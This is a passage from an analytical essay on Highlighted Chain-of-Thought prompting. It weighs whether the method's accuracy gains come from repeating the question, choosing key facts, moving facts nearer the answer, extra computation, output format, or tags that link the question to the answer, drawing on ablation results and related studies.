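Repeating the question produced 1.7 of the 4.1 points gained. Tagging only the question or only the answer added almost nothing more, while tagging both added 2.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that each component helps independently, but they compare each one with ordinary CoT. Every tagged version also repeats the question, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the tags.

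AQUA accounts for much of the tags' apparent benefit. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 83% on it with CoT, 70% with the repeated question and 89.5% with HoT. The 19.5-point gap between the last two scores supplies about a third of the tags' average advantage over repetition. Without AQUA, the total gain is 3.5 points, of which repetition produced 1.9 and the tags 1.6. Gemini-1.5-Flash also has two odd scores with the repeated question, one about 18 points above its usual level and the other about 18 below, but they nearly cancel out in the average.

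In a larger comparison, Nguyen and colleagues ran the two Gemini models five times on 17 benchmarks. Mean accuracy was 85.41% (standard deviation 0.96) with CoT, 85.93% (1.75) with the repeated question and 87.24% (1.38) with HoT. Repetition therefore produced only 0.5 points of HoT's 1.8-point gain over CoT. The tags' 1.3-point advantage over repetition is smaller than the standard deviation for either prompt, although a mean of five runs varies less than a single run.

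Neither comparison included the datasets where tagging helped most, which were puzzles and competition mathematics problems with an unusual added condition. On these, HoT raised accuracy by an average of 7 to 12 points. Repeating the question might also make a model less likely to overlook such a condition, but the comparisons didn't test this.

### Why a second copy helps

When a model reads the first numbers in a problem, the causal mask prevents it from using the final sentence, which says what to calculate. If the prompt repeats the problem, every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested repetition by adding "Read the question again:" and a second copy to the prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, ChatGPT's accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K rose from 78.77%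 to 80.59%. A second copy without those words gave 79.38%, so the instruction may also have helped.

Xu and colleagues support their explanation with a heat map in which tokens in the second copy attend to later parts of the first. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, provide better evidence because they intervened on the model. They gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came first and 54.54% when it came last, where tokens in the answer options couldn't attend to it.

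When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked the options' attention to it, accuracy fell to 42.46%. This was lower than with the passage last, so the blocking probably did some harm of its own. With the passage last, repeating the options after it raised accuracy by 8.2 points, and replacing the options' internal states with those from the passage-first prompt raised it by 6.0 points. Repetition can therefore help through attention, even without tags, because the repeated words can attend to text that came after their first appearance.

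*EchoPrompt* (Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, 2023) had the model write the second copy itself, as HoT does. With an exact copy, an older OpenAI model improved from 61.1% to 63.5% on GSM8K. It scored 63.4% when the experimenters supplied the copy, so the model doesn't seem to need to write the copy itself. When the model rephrased the question instead, having both versions helped. It scored 65.9% with both and 62.1% with only the rephrased one.

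Repetition helps much less when a model reasons before answering. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, compared single and repeated prompts on seven commercial models. When they told the models not to reason, repetition was significantly better in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly worse. With step-by-step reasoning, it was better in 5 of 28 tests and worse in one. They suggest that models often begin their reasoning by restating the question anyway. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B, which gained 3.09 points from repetition when told to answer directly but only 0.67 with its default prompts.

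HoT includes step-by-step reasoning, so repetition should add only a small gain. A small gain fits the half-point improvement on the 17 benchmarks better than the larger improvements on the six datasets.

### Choosing the key facts

To tag the key facts, a model has to decide what they are, and that decision might help it plan a solution. The HoT instruction encourages this by quoting the problem's final sentence and asking for the phrases most relevant to it. The prompt that only repeats the question lacks this request, so the two prompts differ in more than tags.

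The version with tags only in the question scored 0.02 points higher than plain repetition on average, or 0.4 points higher without AQUA. If choosing the facts were enough to improve answers, it should have done clearly better. Repetition can also help without any selection. When Mekala and colleagues had a model repeat problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.8% even though the model copied that sentence too.

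Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, separated the effect of selecting tokens from the effect of repeating them more clearly. They repeated only about 15% of the prompt's tokens, those that a small network picked out as hard to predict from the preceding text. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B scored 66.9% without repetition, 68.3% with the selected tokens repeated and 68.5% with the whole prompt repeated. On a set of science questions, repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less, so the choice of tokens matters.

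But hard-to-predict tokens are not always key facts. For a question about farmers who hunt hawks, the selection included "Wyoming" but left out "hawks". On GSM8K, repeating only the selected tokens raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while repeating the whole prompt raised it by 3.1, so leaving words out may reduce the gain on mathematics problems. These figures come from single runs, and small differences may be due to chance.

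Widjaja and colleagues also found that a plain sentence telling the model to pay attention to the selected tokens worked better than enclosing them in "keyword" tags. This is evidence against the idea that tags are an especially good way to mark important text, but it is weak because these tags enclosed a list of loose words rather than facts within a sentence.

### Bringing the facts closer to the answer

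A tagged copy of the question also puts the facts nearer to the answer. This could matter for long prompts, since models can fail to use evidence they can recite. Du and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model recite the relevant evidence, then giving it a new prompt with only the recited evidence and the question.

This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7% when 26,250 tokens of essays separated the evidence from the question. Accuracy also rose without the essays, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so removing irrelevant text can't explain the whole benefit. The gains for GPT-4o were smaller, at most 4 points on questions about long collections of documents.

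HoT brings the facts closer but leaves the long text in place, so it should capture only part of this benefit. Its gains on long questions were modest, at 1.75 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects, where questions averaged 3,244 tokens, and 0.5 points on a spatial reasoning task with questions of 1,445 tokens. If distance were the main problem HoT solves, these gains should be among its largest.

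The weak results may have other causes. Both tasks were very hard, and no model scored above 19% on either. On the shuffling task, the model's copy of the question averaged only 608 tokens, so the model must have left out most of the text.

### Extra computation

Every token passes through all the model's layers, so a longer response allows more computation before the final answer. But adding just any tokens doesn't seem to be enough. When Leviathan and colleagues padded prompts with periods to the length of a repeated prompt, accuracy did not improve. Mekala and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% with one extra copy of the question to 59.9% with five, as the model began to repeat itself in its reasoning.

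Tags might still be more useful for computation than periods, because a model can store information about a fact in them. But the number of tags does not explain the ablation results. With tags only in the answer, the models wrote about 15 tags per response, compared with 22 in the full version. They had about two-thirds as many tags but only 4% of the full version's advantage over repetition, or about a quarter when AQUA is excluded.

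That version did not work quite as intended, because the larger models also put a few tags in the question. Its weak results are more surprising as a result, since those models were closer to the full method than its name implies.

### Format and agreement between answers

The examples in a HoT prompt follow a strict layout, which may make a model's responses more uniform. Nguyen and colleagues ran Gemini-1.5-Flash five times on each question. On a task of ordering seven objects, all five answers agreed for 62.4% of questions with HoT and 51.2% with CoT, but accuracy rose by only 4.4 points. A more uniform format could therefore lower the SelfCheckGPT score, which depends on such agreement, without making the answers more accurate.

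*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) reports that repeating an instruction raised the share of responses that passed a set of automatic format checks from 90.22% to 93.17%, while accuracy stayed at 60.21%. Individual answers changed, but about as many got worse as got better.

Format can raise measured accuracy more directly if it makes the model state a final answer. On AQUA, one model gave no final answer in 7.7% of its CoT responses but always gave one with HoT. Completing those responses could add several points even if the model understood the problems no better. HoT raised accuracy on AQUA by an average of 5 points across five models, so format may explain a good part of the gain for at least one of them.

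More consistent answers probably don't explain all of the improvement, however. If HoT only reduced random variation, taking the most common of several CoT answers should help about as much. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this kind of voting with both methods on the 17 benchmarks, accuracy rose to 86.22% with CoT and 88.79% with HoT, so the gap between them grew from 1.8 to 2.6 points. Voting can't correct an error that a model makes in most of its samples, and HoT seems to prevent some of these errors.

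### Links between the question and the answer

The ablation suggests that tagging may also help because the tags in the question and answer work as a pair. Writing a numbered tag in the answer may lead the model to look up the matching fact in the question instead of relying on an earlier step or a familiar solution. This would explain why tagging only the question or only the answer did so little.

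Nguyen and colleagues tested the links by moving the answer tags in the prompt's examples to random phrases while leaving the question tags in place. In one example, a tag in the answer enclosed "6 hours yesterday", but the corresponding tag in the question enclosed "entire shift while humming a tune". Accuracy fell by an average of 2.13 points compared with normal HoT but was still 1.21 points above CoT.

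The drop supports the idea that the links matter, but it was very uneven across tasks. Accuracy fell by 9.93 points on AQUA, by 0.8 on a navigation task and by 0.5 on GSM8K. AQUA accounts for about two-thirds or more of the average drop. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models shown the misplaced tags on AQUA were less likely to write tags at all. If so, the AQUA drop shows the effect of missing tags rather than misplaced ones.

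The remaining gain of 1.21 points doesn't show that tag position is unimportant either, because the models still repeated the question and the examples still showed them how to tag it correctly. Nguyen and colleagues think the models may also have kept placing answer tags sensibly despite the bad examples. A stricter test would misplace the tags in the model's own response, then have the model continue from there.

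The wording of the tags seems to matter less. Nguyen and colleagues tried several tag names on GPT-4o with 200 questions per dataset. "Fact" did best, but "important" did no better overall than the neutral "data". "Important" scored 54% and "data" 56% on spatial questions, 92.5% and 92% on one set of math problems, and both scored 95% on another. If tags worked mainly by marking phrases as important, "important" should have done better than "data".

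### What attention could still explain

Most of these explanations involve attention. Repeating text helps because tokens in the second copy can attend to the first, and a numbered tag can help only if the model finds the matching fact. Some format effects, such as getting the model to state a final answer, are exceptions. So evidence that repetition or links explain the improvement is not evidence against attention in general.

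Tagging the question but not the answer was hardly better than repetition alone. This is a problem for the simpler idea that tags make key facts stand out, because tags in the question should then help even if the answer has none. Attention on the tags could still matter when the model writes a matching tag in the answer, which would make it part of the linking explanation.

An experimenter could test this by having the model repeat the question without tags, list the key facts as plain numbered sentences, and cite those numbers as it reasons. If it did as well as with HoT, the benefit would come from choosing and citing facts, however much attention the tags receive. If it did worse, even with responses of similar length and equally complete final answers, the tags themselves would have to contribute to the benefit.
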